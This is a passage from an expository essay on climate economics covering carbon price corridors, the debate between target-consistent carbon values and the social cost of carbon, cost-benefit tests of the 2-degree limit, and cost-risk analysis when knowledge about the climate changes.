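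Interest rates also affect the switching price, since most of the cost of a nuclear plant comes before it sells any electricity. In calculations made for the Commission, nuclear power could compete with gas at a carbon price of €60 a tonne if investors in both required an 8% return. A government guarantee that lowered the required return on nuclear to 5% reduced the switching price to €20. If investors thought nuclear risky and required 12.5%, it rose to €132.

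The Commission also used national studies of how a country could end most of its emissions. One Canadian study compared a carbon price alone with one combined with strict standards for buildings, vehicles and large factories. The standards halved the carbon price that Canada needed to reach the same emissions in 2050.

The global models, which cover every country and sector, gave the widest range of prices. The Commission attributed the highest price to a model in which one technology can hardly replace another. The lowest came from a model in which everyone foresees future prices perfectly, combined with a scenario in which people use little energy even without climate policy.

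| Evidence | Dollars per tonne of CO2 in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Business and investor panel, electricity only | 30–100 |
| IEA scenario for 2 degrees | 100 in rich countries, 75 in large emerging economies |
| IEA scenario for a two-thirds chance of staying below 2 degrees | 120 in rich countries, 90 in emerging economies |
| Global models, better than two-thirds chance of staying below 2 degrees | 15–360 |

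### The corridor

The Commission concluded that the Paris goal called for a carbon price of at least $40–80 a tonne by 2020 and at least $50–100 by 2030, so long as governments also had supportive policies in place. These figures are for an explicit price, which emitters pay through a tax or a permit market. Because the minimum is a range rather than a single number, it is unclear whether a country with a price of $60 in 2030 would have done enough.

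The corridor is much narrower than the range of prices in the evidence because the commission's members used their judgement to discard the extremes. They rejected very low prices because governments would then have to rely on other policies, which might require expensive cuts in one sector while leaving cheap ones undone in another, and because a high price gives investors an early signal. They set aside prices above $100 because these generally came from scenarios with slow technical progress or little help from other policies.

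These are reasonable grounds for discarding $15 and $360, but they don't explain why the 2030 range should start at $50 rather than $35 or $65. The IEA's $120 for rich countries also lies above the top of the corridor, though the Commission described that scenario without criticising it.

The corridor is lower than many model prices because the carbon price in a model usually represents all climate policy. It is also based on a looser goal than the one many governments now cite. The IPCC's 2022 median price for 2030 was $90 for a two-thirds chance of limiting warming to 2 degrees, which is inside the corridor, but $220 for 1.5 degrees. Few scenarios for 1.5 degrees existed when the Commission wrote its report.

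Both edges of the corridor rise by about 2.3% a year, less than half the 5% discount rate in the earlier worked example, so the corridor doesn't follow Hotelling's rule at that rate. The Commission preferred a strong price at the start. It accepted that this would make the first years harder, but thought it might avoid large increases later.

Poorer countries may start below the corridor because other policies may cost them less and a carbon price raises harder questions about who pays. A single world price minimises the total cost in dollars, but a dollar matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Rich countries could compensate poor ones and keep the single price, but the Commission judged that such transfers were limited and costly in practice. It wanted prices to converge as incomes did. Until then, the world forgoes some cheap emissions cuts in poorer countries, and heavy industry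 has some reason to move there, though the Commission found no sign that this had happened yet.

With so many conditions, the corridor is hard to prove wrong. The Commission allowed that the world could reach the Paris goal with lower prices at first if other policies were stronger or prices rose more later. A government that charges $10 can therefore say that its regulations make up the difference. The Commission proposed watching emissions and raising the price if they didn't fall fast enough, which is Baumol and Oates's procedure for cleaning up a river. But no authority can raise the carbon price worldwide the way their river authority could raise its own tax.

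### Progress since 2017

When the Commission reported, 85% of the world's emissions had no carbon price, and about three quarters of the rest were priced below $10 a tonne. A permit in the European Union's market cost €5.19, according to BloombergNEF.

Prices have risen since, but most are still far below the corridor. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, double that of a decade ago, according to the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026). Averaged over all emissions, including those that carry no price, it is about $6.

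American consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, so the corridor for 2030 is now about $67 to $133 in current dollars. The World Bank reports that carbon prices rose by 7% in the past year. At that pace, the average price would be about $27 in 2030. Reaching even the original lower bound of $50 would take increases of about 24% a year.

Cayol, Cárdenas Monar and colleagues (2025), in *Global carbon accounts 2025*, found that 20% of the emissions covered by a carbon price were priced in line with the Commission's recommendations, or 5–6% of global emissions. They quote the corridor in its original dollars, so adjusting it for inflation would probably reduce the share. About 74% of covered emissions had a price below $20.

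Many firms also receive free permits or tax exemptions. Excluding the emissions these cover, only 6% of the world's emissions carried a price, a share unchanged since 2023. A firm with free permits still gains by cutting emissions, because it can sell the permits it doesn't use, but the government collects no revenue to return to households.

The Commission also insisted that prices be credible, since a company deciding whether to build a cleaner factory cares about the price in fifteen years. Canada abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025. According to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*, this was the main reason global carbon tax revenue fell by 20% that year. Revenue from permit markets rose by 13%.

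Emissions are at a record high, so regulations and subsidies have not made up for low carbon prices.

### The case for replacing the social cost of carbon

The corridor was advice about what emitters should pay. In 2021 Stern and Stiglitz argued that governments should also use target-consistent figures as carbon values, in place of the social cost of carbon (SCC). President Biden had just ordered a new estimate of the SCC, and the interim figure was $51 a tonne, rising to $62 for 2030. In *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (2021), Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor concluded that standard models were at fault for recommending much less action than governments had agreed on. They developed this argument with Kristina Karlsson in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (2022).

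1. Damage models work by averaging over possible outcomes, which requires a list of outcomes and their probabilities. For severe warming nobody has either, and more research will not supply them.
2. Governments have therefore asked a different question, which Stern and colleagues call the guardrail approach. They asked what it would take to avoid the most extreme damage and whether the cost was acceptable, and they settled on well below 2 degrees.
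3. Once governments have a target, officials need a carbon value that helps to meet it, and $62 in 2030 was too low.
4. A target-consistent value is also easier to estimate. It depends on the cost of mostly known technologies over about thirty years, whereas the SCC depends on every kind of harm, everywhere, for centuries.

The point about unknown outcomes is serious, and it supports Weitzman's weaker claim that the answer depends on assumptions the data can't settle. But most of the flaws Stern and colleagues list can be repaired. For example, they object that regional averages hide how much harder warming hits the poor, and that the models assume climate damage doesn't affect economic growth. They also expected that correcting just a few such flaws would bring the SCC roughly into line with a target-consistent price.

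EPA soon corrected several of these problems with the SCC. Its 2023 report put the SCC for 2030 at $230, more than twice the corridor's upper limit of $100. An agency that had replaced the SCC with the corridor in 2021 would have been using a much lower price than EPA's by 2023. By 2022 Stern and colleagues were treating $100 as a minimum, because governments had moved towards targets of 1.5 degrees and net zero.

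The claim that governments weighed the risks and costs before choosing is weaker. The two-degree limit began as a rule of thumb, and negotiators adopted it partly because they could not agree on anything more exact. Governments had much better evidence by the Paris Agreement. But if their choice of target shows how much weight they give the risks, so do their policies, which put the world on course for much more warming than the target allows.

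The corridor is also difficult to use for appraising policy, because it is a price for a tax that works alongside standards and subsidies. Suppose a country has a $75 tax and also needs a building standard that cuts emissions for $150 a tonne. If officials value each tonne at $75, they will reject the standard, even though the $75 tax is only enough if the standard exists. The value used in appraisal has to reflect the cost of the last tonne cut by any policy.

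### Pricing only the next few years

Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020) offered a more modest target-based price in *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon*. A government picks a date for net zero and a path of emissions that leads there. Modellers then estimate the price that would keep the country on that path for the next decade or so, given its other policies, and update the estimate as costs and technology change. This avoids having to estimate the cost of cutting the last tonne in 2050, which may depend on technologies that hardly exist today.

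Kaufman et al. (2020) estimated that the United States would need a carbon price of $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030 to reach net zero by 2050. The results were most sensitive to oil prices and other policies. When oil is expensive, people drive less and buy more electric cars anyway, so a lower carbon price is enough.

The range is narrow partly because the government has already settled the hardest question by choosing an emissions path. In the worked example, the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and the marginal abatement cost rises by $10 with each billion tonnes cut. If emissions fall in a straight line from 2025, the price in 2030 is $80 if they reach zero in 2050, $133 if in 2040, and $57 if in 2060. Kaufman and colleagues accept that the choice of path only "imperfectly balances" costs and benefits, in the words of a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory summary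 of their work.

Their prices also roughly double in five years, far faster than any plausible discount rate. By Hotelling's rule, a country could emit the same total at lower cost by cutting more in 2025 and less in 2030. A government may still prefer the gentler start, but the price is then cost-effective only for that path.

### What a target price cannot check

Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) replied to Stern and Stiglitz in *Science* that August. They pointed out that a target-consistent price doesn't measure benefits, so an agency that uses it can't tell whether a policy is worth what it costs. They also made four other objections.

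Politicians choose the target behind a target-consistent price, so the price can change whenever the government does. The first Trump administration had no emissions target, so its target-consistent price would have been zero. Defenders of the SCC argued that it rests on science and that regular peer review would make it harder for a hostile government to undercut. But the second Trump administration has almost entirely abandoned the SCC. A target would have fared no better, since the United States has also left the Paris Agreement.

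Models often reach strict targets by assuming that technologies such as power plants that burn crops and bury the CO2 will spread quickly. Aldy and colleagues cite model prices of $135 to $5,500 a tonne for 1.5 degrees, and say that target-consistent prices for 2 degrees vary more than the US government's simulations of the SCC. Stern and colleagues cite SCC estimates from below zero to more than $2,000 and conclude that the SCC varies more than target-consistent prices. Each side compares the whole literature on the other's approach with a narrower set of results from its own. The government's simulations used only three models, so they left out much of the disagreement about damage. Stern and colleagues' narrow ranges come from near-term prices for one agreed goal. Dietz and Fankhauser's much narrower range for abatement costs also came from a single target, and it probably doesn't extend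 to 1.5 degrees.

US courts and executive orders have required agencies to compare the benefits of major rules with their costs, and a target-consistent price can't meet that requirement because it doesn't measure benefits. Stern and colleagues answer that governments compared the two, at least implicitly, when they chose the target. DECC had warned about this circularity.

They also suggest a fallback, which is to keep the damage model but cap greenhouse gases at a chosen level. In the example from the first section, a tonne does £60 of damage and parliament requires cuts that cost £100 for the last tonne. Such a model would give a price of £100, made up of £60 for the damage and £40 for the limit. This is useful if the agency publishes both parts, since readers could see how much of the price depends on evidence of harm and how much on the decision to have a limit. Publishing only the £100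 and calling it the SCC would hide that split.

Aldy and colleagues call target-consistent pricing a "go-it-alone approach", whereas the SCC includes damage in all countries and so encourages each country to treat the others' losses as its own. DECC made nearly the opposite argument in 2009. Neither method can stop a country from doing little if it wants to.

The objection about benefits is the most important, and its strength depends on whether the target is binding. Under an enforced legal cap, as in the earlier example of the British road, the abatement cost is the right value whatever the damage. But President Biden's goal of net zero by 2050 was a pledge, and no law capped total US emissions. Cuts elsewhere would mostly not have offset an extra tonne from an American road, so the right value was the damage it did. Aldy and colleagues were therefore right on this point about the United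 States, while Britain had a better case for its own method.

### The French values

France also has a legal target of net zero by 2050, and it uses a target-consistent value for public investment. A government commission under the economist Alain Quinet set the first series in 2008, with a value of €100 a tonne for 2030. By 2019 the target was stricter and less time was left to meet it, and a second commission under Quinet raised the 2030 value to €250, rising to €500 in 2040 and €775 in 2050. This supports Aldy and colleagues' point that the price follows the target, but the French method does not show whether the stricter target was better.

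| Figure for 2030 | Per tonne of CO2 | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Commission, 2017 | at least $50–100 | Well below 2 degrees, alongside other policies |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2020 | $77–124 | US net zero by 2050, alongside other policies |
| US interim SCC, 2021 | $62 | Damage, 3% discount rate |
| EPA, 2023 | $230 | Damage, 2% discount rate |
| France, 2019 | €250 | National net zero by 2050 |
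| United Kingdom, 2021 | £280 | Global scenarios for 1.5 degrees |

The figures use different currencies and price years, but the gaps between them are too large for that to matter much. Both damage-based figures fall within the range of the target-based ones, so neither method reliably produces the higher price.

The French figures also show how far a carbon value can be from a carbon price. The government had planned to raise its carbon tax every year, but froze it at €44.60 a tonne after the "yellow vest" protests over fuel costs in late 2018. Officials comparing railway lines or insulation schemes were then told to value a tonne saved in 2030 at €250, more than five times the frozen tax rate.

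## Whether the two-degree target passes a cost-benefit test

The British and French carbon values follow from climate targets, so they are only as sound as those targets. Economists can test a target with the models they use to estimate the SCC. These models can add up the damage from a century of emissions as well as from one extra tonne, and economists can compare that total with the cost of avoiding the damage.

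Published assessments of the 2-degree limit range from clear support to rejection. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that 2 degrees is the best possible limit, that it is better than doing little, and that it is reasonable insurance against disaster. A study can support one of these claims and contradict another.

### How a model arrives at an optimal temperature

Nordhaus's model, DICE, treats the world as a single economy that divides its output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. Emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys some of the output. The model finds the division that gives the highest total well-being over several centuries, giving less weight to later well-being. The "optimal" temperature is the warming that occurs on this best path, rather than a limit set in advance, and the same calculation produces the SCC. On that path, cutting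 the last tonne costs as much as the damage it prevents.

The same logic applies in a much cruder example. Suppose the world would warm by 4 degrees without any climate policy, T degrees of warming would cost 0.3% × T² of output, and limiting warming to T degrees would cost 0.6% × (4 − T)² of output.

| Warming | Damage (% of output) | Cost of cuts (% of output) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C (no policy) | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
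| 3 °C | 2.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 2.7 °C | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 °C | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 °C | 0.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

The sum of abatement costs and damage is lowest at about 2.7 degrees, so that is the optimal limit. A 2-degree limit is still better than no policy, because cuts that cost 2.4% of output avoid damage worth 3.6%. Every limit between 1.3 and 4 degrees is better than no policy, so passing that test does not show that a limit is optimal.

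Doubling the weight on damage in the example would lower the optimum to 2.0 degrees, and halving it would raise the optimum to 3.2. Damage weighs more if warming does more harm or if the discount rate is lower, so the disputes over the SCC also apply to the optimal temperature. The optimum also depends on the cost of cutting emissions, and doubling that cost would raise it to 3.2 degrees as well.

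### From 3.5 degrees to below 2

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) reported optimal warming of over 3 degrees in 2100, which others usually quote as 3.5. In his model, warming passed 4 degrees without policy. He assumed that 3 degrees of warming would reduce output by 2%. When he multiplied the damage by three and a half, the optimum was still 3 degrees. The philosopher Kelleher points out in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize* that Nordhaus's stated optimum has varied. Nordhaus gave 2.8 degrees in a 2013 book and 4 on a slide for the lecture.

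In 2020, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues updated DICE one part at a time in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*. They first corrected the climate module, which had exaggerated how much each tonne of CO2 raises its atmospheric concentration when total emissions are low, making low temperatures look almost unattainable. This brought optimal warming to just under 3 degrees. Using a damage function from a newer survey, in which 3 degrees of warming costs 6.7% of output, lowered it to 2.2 degrees, and assuming deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases lowered it to 2.0. Nordhaus had tried damage from the same survey and got 3 degrees, so the old climate module probably accounted for much of his result.

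Hänsel and colleagues found an optimum of 2.0 degrees of warming with Nordhaus's discounting. They also ran the model once for each of 173 experts, using that expert's views on the two ethical terms in Ramsey's formula. The optimum was below 2 degrees in 76% of these runs and below 1.5 degrees in 32%. With the median value of each term, it was 1.4 degrees.

One of their updates makes the target look slightly better than it should. They took the lower emissions of methane and other gases from a different model, so DICE left out the cost of achieving them. This update lowered warming by only about 0.2 degrees. They also note that DICE assumes a known future, and that a government wanting to be 95% sure of staying under 2 degrees would have to cut emissions faster than in their central path.

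Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, changed only the damage function in DICE. They adjusted it to reproduce the losses implied by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, who had found that warming slows economic growth in countries above a certain temperature. The optimal warming was then 2 degrees. When they repeated the calculation with 1,000 versions of the damage estimate, to allow for uncertainty in the historical data, the median optimum was 2.1 degrees, with a likely range of 1.8 to 3.

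They explain this stability by the shape of the cost curve. Holding warming close to its present level is almost infinitely expensive, so once damage is high enough to push optimal warming near that level, raising damage further makes little difference. Their damage estimates extrapolate from past weather and, as they acknowledge, are contested for that reason.

Glanemann and colleagues also found that if doubling CO2 warms the planet by 4 degrees instead of 2.9, the optimal warming rises from 2 degrees to 2.4, because every temperature limit then costs more to meet. A government that followed the model would therefore accept more warming if the climate proved more sensitive, though it would also cut emissions more sharply.

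Van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren (2021), in *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, thought that both 2020 studies had considered too narrow a range of assumptions. They ran a simple model with all 405 combinations of five economic futures, three damage functions, three levels of abatement cost, three discounting assumptions and three values for warming per tonne. With their middle damage function and a low discount rate, optimal warming was very close to 2 degrees. Varying the discounting and abatement costs moved it between 1.1 and 3.5 degrees. Across all combinations, the damage function accounted for 58% of the variation in optimal warming, discounting for 15% and abatement costs for 14%.

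Carbon removal can also make the Paris goals look optimal. Rebonato, Kainth and colleagues, in *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions*, added it to a version of DICE and found that warming of 1.5 to 2 degrees by 2100 was optimal. Their result depends on removal playing a very large part, and that removal may never happen.

### The case against, and Nordhaus's revision

Tol's central estimate in *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (2022) is that meeting the targets would cost 3.8% to 5.6% of GDP in 2100 and bring benefits of 2.8% to 3.2%. The targets pass a cost-benefit test only if people are very averse to risk and the discount rate is low. Tol calls two of his assumptions unrealistic: that governments choose the cheapest cuts, and that people stay as vulnerable to warming as they are now. Replacing either with a more realistic one would probably make the targets look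 worse, since real policies cost more than the cheapest cuts and richer societies usually cope better with heat and floods.

In *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta used models of physical impacts such as floods to estimate that 3 degrees of warming would cost 10% to 12% of GDP by 2100, against about 2% if warming stayed well below 2 degrees. The avoided damage is therefore about 8% to 10% of GDP, roughly three times Tol's figure. They found benefits of 1.5 to 3.9 times the costs and an optimum below 2 degrees, without counting health, lost species or tipping points. If their damage estimates were combined with Tol's costs, the targets would pass comfortably. The disagreement is mostly over damage, where Tol himself says the uncertainty is larger.

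Nordhaus's estimate of optimal warming has since moved closer to two degrees. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) raised the damage from 3 degrees of warming to 3.1% of output. Of this, 1.6 percentage points came from published studies, 1 point from tipping points, and 0.5 points from a judgement about what the studies miss. They also replaced the model's carbon cycle and let governments cut gases other than CO2. Optimal warming in 2100 fell to 2.6 degrees, one degree below their projection for current policy.

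Their discount rate starts at about 4.5% and declines over time. A 2-degree limit passes their test with a constant rate of 2%, EPA's central rate in 2023, and it also passes if damage is about three times as high. They could not find a realistic path to 1.5 degrees, because emissions would have had to fall almost to zero within five years. Unless the world cut emissions implausibly fast, output would have had to fall by about 75%.

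The optimal path also exceeds a 2-degree limit by more than its 2.6 degrees of warming in 2100 suggests. The world is cutting only 84% of its emissions by then, so the planet is still warming, whereas the limit applies in every year.

### Damage studies that failed

The cost-benefit result depends heavily on damage estimates, so errors in them matter. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that the world was already committed to an income loss of 19% within 26 years, regardless of future emissions. They put this loss at six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 degrees over the same period. Central banks used the study in their climate scenarios.

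In 2025 other economists traced much of the result to faulty figures for Uzbekistan from the late 1990s. Leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data and revised their method, which widened the likely range for mid-century losses from 11–29% to 6–31%. They accepted that the changes were too large for a correction, and *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

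The retraction leaves the optimal temperatures above unchanged, because all of those studies came out earlier and used other damage estimates. The sixfold comparison was never a cost-benefit test of the target, because it counted losses that will happen whatever the world emits, and cutting emissions cannot prevent those. A cost-benefit test counts only the damage that differs between a high-emissions and a low-emissions future. Most of that damage comes after 2050, when removing Uzbekistan from the data made the largest difference. The retraction therefore withdrew one of the highest estimates of what the target would save, but the corrected figures are still far above those in DICE.

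Other errors have understated the damage from warming. Tol's 2009 survey of damage estimates showed net benefits from warming of less than about 2 degrees, but two of the estimates were missing their minus signs. After he corrected and updated the survey in 2014, the average effect was harmful at every level of warming. Nordhaus had used the original survey as the starting point for the damage function in the 2013 version of DICE. Glanemann and colleagues later adapted that version but replaced its damage function.

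Recent work has mostly raised the damage estimates. In 2025 Timothy Neal, Ben Newell and Andy Pitman argued that earlier studies had missed how bad weather elsewhere affects each country, for instance through trade. Adding global weather to the usual methods raised the projected loss in 2100 under very high emissions from about 11% of GDP per person to about 40%, and lowered the optimal warming in DICE from about 2.7 degrees to 1.7. Bilal and Känzig's SCC of more than $1,200, published in its final form in 2026, also supports a lower optimum, since the last tonne cut in 2050 on Barrage and Nordhaus's 2-degree path costs only $200. Both damage estimates rely on swings in a single global temperature series, so they share a weakness and are not fully independent evidence.

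### Optimal, better than little, or insurance

These studies use "passes the cost-benefit test" in two senses. Barrage and Nordhaus, like Glanemann and colleagues, mean that 2 degrees is the optimum. Others mean only that the benefits exceed the costs, as the Climate Change Committee did when it reported a benefit-cost ratio of 3.3 for Britain's net-zero path. Van der Wijst and colleagues distinguished the two in 2021. They found that a 2-degree limit saved more than it cost in 95% of the combinations of assumptions with medium or high damage, although the optimum was often a different temperature. With the damage function from the 2016 version of DICE, the limit saved more than it cost in only 40% of combinations.

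Barrage and Nordhaus's figures show how far apart the two claims can be. The gains are in present value, in 2019 dollars.

| Policy | Warming in 2100 | Carbon price in 2050 | Gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 3.6 °C | about $12 | none |
| Paris pledges, extended to 2100 | about 3.1 °C | $63 | $85 trillion |
| Optimum | 2.6 °C | $115 | $120 trillion |
| 2-degree cap | 2 °C | $200 | $107 trillion |

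In this model the 2-degree limit is not optimal, but it captures about 90% of the largest possible gain. Even the extended pledges capture about 70%. Most of the gain comes from leaving the present path, and the choice between 2 and 2.6 degrees matters much less. Nordhaus's work can be cited against the 2-degree limit, but in the same work current policy does far worse than the limit.

In the table, choosing the 2-degree cap over the optimum as insurance costs $12.4 trillion, or about 0.2% of the present value of the world's future consumption. If warming between 2 and 2.6 degrees could set off a disaster that destroyed a tenth of that value, the cap would have to lower the chance of the disaster by about 1.9 percentage points to be worth its cost. A smaller reduction would be enough if people would pay extra to avoid large losses.

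Nobody knows whether the cap would lower the chance by that much. The premium is also a best case, because Barrage and Nordhaus assume every country joins from 2025 at the same carbon price. At their discount rates, a collapse that began in 2200 would count for little, so only a very large one would amount to a tenth of the total. Still, the insurance claim looks more secure than the claim that 2 degrees is optimal. It requires only a modest chance of a serious disaster, whereas the optimum moves by a degree or more when economists change the damage function.

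None of the optimal temperatures can settle the insurance question, because DICE and most of its variants follow a single expected future and either leave out the fat tail or allow for it with a small adjustment. Adair Turner (2019), the first chair of the Climate Change Committee, called Nordhaus's method a misguided way to make decisions "under extreme uncertainty". That criticism is fair when applied to anyone who treats 3.5 degrees as a goal, but less fair when applied to using the model to estimate the premium. DICE also gives reason not to extend the insurance argument to every limit, since its estimated premium for 1.5 degrees is ruinous.

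### If the limit is a duty

Some critics reject the cost-benefit test itself. *The disconnect between economics and climate science* (2019), from the Union for Radical Political Economics, criticises Nordhaus for choosing a temperature by maximising total benefits minus costs. The political philosopher Simon Caney argues that climate change threatens human rights to life, health and subsistence, and that gains to some people cannot justify violating the rights of others. A factory's owners can't justify poisoning a village's well by showing that their profits exceed the money value of the villagers' lives. In a cost-benefit analysis, however, cheap energy in rich countries today can outweigh deaths from heat in poor countries in 2090.

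Two courts have also ruled on climate policy without asking whether the benefits of emissions cuts would exceed their costs. The Dutch Supreme Court based its 2019 ruling on the rights to life and to private and family life, and the European Court of Human Rights relied on the right to private and family life in its ruling against Switzerland.

Nordhaus accepts that people have good moral grounds for objecting when economists put a price on ill health or the drowning of an entire island culture, but he argues that leaving such losses out is worse than valuing them roughly. Economists can also partly address the objection by giving extra weight to losses suffered by the worst off, though DICE can't do this because it has a single average consumer. Hänsel and colleagues list such weighting among the alternatives that a fuller analysis should consider.

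He is less willing to accept a limit set without regard to its cost. If reaching 1.5 degrees meant deep cuts in living standards in poor countries, he says, it would amount to "burning down the village to save it". This is a good objection to enforcing a limit at any cost, because expensive energy can also violate poor people's right to subsistence. A distinction that the philosopher Henry Shue drew in the 1990s partly answers it. Emissions from a subsistence farmer's rice field serve a basic need and those from a rich family's holiday flights do not, so the duty to cut emissions falls on the rich first.

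An appeal to rights also has trouble justifying a limit of 2 degrees in particular. Warming of well under 1.5 degrees has already killed people, so a strict right not to be harmed by other people's emissions would have ruled it out. A 2-degree limit permits many more such deaths. Anyone who defends that limit as a duty has already decided how much harm is tolerable given the cost of preventing it. Most defenders of rights accept that a high enough cost can override a right, much as Bishop's clause allows for the protection of a species.

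The duty still changes how people should weigh the costs. A government that accepts it can't offset one person's death with another's cheaper petrol, and has to justify each exception to the people it harms. But it needs cost estimates to know when an exception is defensible. An extra cost of 0.2% of world consumption, if the rich bear it, is a weak excuse for letting warming exceed 2 degrees, but losing three quarters of world output to stay below 1.5 degrees would itself violate rights on an enormous scale.

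## Fixed limits when knowledge changes

A government can't be certain of keeping warming below 2 degrees, so in practice a 2-degree limit means a required probability of staying below it, such as two in three. Keeping that probability fixed can lead to odd decisions as scientists learn more about the climate over the coming decades.

### Choosing the probability

In the earlier worked example, at a 5% discount rate, the starting price is $44 a tonne for the remaining carbon budget that gives a 50% chance of staying below 2 degrees, $58 for a 67% chance and $75 for an 83% chance. Scientists can estimate the budget for each probability, but how much risk to accept is a value judgement, as is the choice of 2 degrees.

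Governments have said little about how likely staying within the limit must be. In 2011 the UN climate conference in Durban referred to a "likely chance" of staying below 2 degrees. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, took "likely" to mean at least 66%, following the IPCC's guidance to its authors, and presented this as a pragmatic reading. In the worked example, moving from an even chance to roughly that probability raises the starting price by about a third, so a convention for writing scientific reports can have a large effect on policy.

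A limit on the probability of exceeding a temperature target also treats all failures the same, however large. Suppose two policies each have a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2 degrees of warming, but failure means 2.1 degrees under one and 4 degrees under the other. If the limit allows a one-in-three chance, both policies are acceptable, and a planner who wants the cheapest acceptable policy will probably choose the one that risks 4 degrees.

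### When information looks harmful

In 2011 Matthias Schmidt, Hermann Held and colleagues objected that if the required probability of staying within a limit never changes, better information can raise the expected cost of meeting that requirement. Researchers in other fields had noticed this problem in the 1970s.

Suppose the climate is equally likely to be mild, middling or sensitive. The costs below are present values from the same worked example.

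| Climate | Budget that keeps warming below 2 °C (billion tonnes) | Cost of keeping to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,500 | $19 trillion |
| Middling | 1,000 | $36 trillion |
| Sensitive | 500 | $71 trillion |

A planner who needs a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees, and has no further information, chooses the 1,000-billion budget. It meets that limit in two of the three climates and costs $36 trillion.

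If scientists discover the true climate before the cuts begin, the planner has to adopt the budget that fits it, at an average cost of $42 trillion. A planner who looked only at cost would pay up to $6 trillion to prevent the discovery.

With the discovery, the extra $6 trillion buys certainty that the world will stay below 2 degrees, which would cost $71 trillion without the discovery. The planner ignores this gain because cost-effectiveness analysis counts only costs. *Cost Risk Analysis* (Held 2020) reports a reviewer's suggestion that nobody should use such a method to value information. That is a fair reply, but governments still need some method for deciding how much to spend on climate research.

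Late information can also make a fixed limit impossible to meet. After 16 years on the cheapest path to the 1,000-billion budget, the world has emitted about 524 billion tonnes. If scientists then find that the climate is sensitive, emissions have already exceeded the 500-billion budget. Without large-scale carbon removal, every plan fails to meet the limit, and the limit gives the planner no basis for choosing among them.

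The planner could instead require a two-thirds chance of meeting the limit on average across all three discoveries. The cheapest plan would then cost only $18 trillion on average. It would meet the limit in the mild and middling climates but make no cuts in the sensitive one, where warming is most dangerous.

### Charging for the risk

Schmidt and colleagues proposed cost-risk analysis as a remedy. It lets the planner cross the limit but penalizes the risk of doing so, and the planner minimizes the sum of that penalty and the cost of cutting emissions.

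Their first version penalized the probability of crossing the limit, regardless of how far the temperature went past it. Neubersch and colleagues found that a planner could then respond to bad news by abandoning emissions cuts. If the penalty for crossing 2 degrees is $60 trillion, the 1,000-billion budget is still the best choice without further information. But if the climate proves sensitive, staying below 2 degrees costs $71 trillion, so it is cheaper to accept the penalty and stop cutting, since warming beyond the limit adds nothing to the penalty.

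To prevent this, Neubersch and colleagues added the "Axiom of Sacrifice Inhibition", under which, if the world has already emitted too much, the new best budget should be larger by the excess and no more. This requires a penalty that rises at least in proportion to the overshoot. They chose the mildest such penalty, which is proportional to the number of degrees above the limit in each year.

In a simplified version, the penalty is $120 trillion for each degree that peak warming exceeds the limit. Suppose CO2 can cause another half degree of warming before the world reaches 2 degrees. In the sensitive climate, the 1,000-billion budget then leads to 2.5 degrees and the same $60 trillion penalty as before. Without further information, the planner still chooses that budget. But a planner who learns that the climate is sensitive keeps to the limit, because each tonne beyond 500 billion saves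 at most $102 and adds $120 to the penalty. The information lowers the expected total of costs and penalties from $56 trillion to $42 trillion, so it is now worth $14 trillion.

Cost-risk analysis also caps the carbon price at the penalty that one more tonne is expected to add, whereas a strict limit lets the price rise as high as needed to meet it. If the climate's response to emissions is known to be middling but delay has left only 500 billion tonnes to emit, a strict limit needs a starting price of $102. Under cost-risk analysis, each extra tonne adds only $60 to the penalty, so the planner charges $60 and accepts about 0.17 degrees of overshoot. The $60 resembles an SCC from a damage function that is zero up to 2 degrees and then rises linearly, except that the slope of the penalty comes from a political target rather than evidence of damage.

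Neubersch and colleagues set the penalty so that, without new information, the world has a 66% chance of staying below 2 degrees. In their model, the resulting policy is close to the fixed-limit policy until about 2050, then cuts emissions more deeply. It costs 1.5% of consumption, compared with 1.3% under the fixed limit. Learning in 2015 instead of 2075 how the climate responds would have been worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year, or up to a third of the cost of cutting emissions. The objection to fixed limits therefore matters a great deal for research budgets and for reacting to bad news, but much less for what to build in the next two decades.

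Researchers can also combine the penalty with damage estimates. University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes a model by Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz that counts harm to farming, health and labour productivity directly and keeps a penalty for everything else. These three harms account for 58% of the risk implied by a 2-degree limit with a 65% chance of being met. The other 42% covers harms that nobody has estimated well and any caution governments put into the target, and the calculation can't separate the two.

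Held found that cost-risk analysis has a version of the problem in Weitzman's dismal theorem. If the probability of extreme warming falls slowly enough, one more tonne of emissions adds an infinite amount to the expected penalty. The planner could shrink the penalty per degree towards zero until the method gives the intended 66%. But if later evidence ruled out the extreme cases, the tiny remaining penalty would give no reason to cut emissions. Held suggests ignoring further warming beyond some very high temperature, since nobody would care whether a planet as hot as Venus became one degree hotter. That makes sense, but choosing the cut-off is another judgement that data can't settle.

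### Prices or quantities

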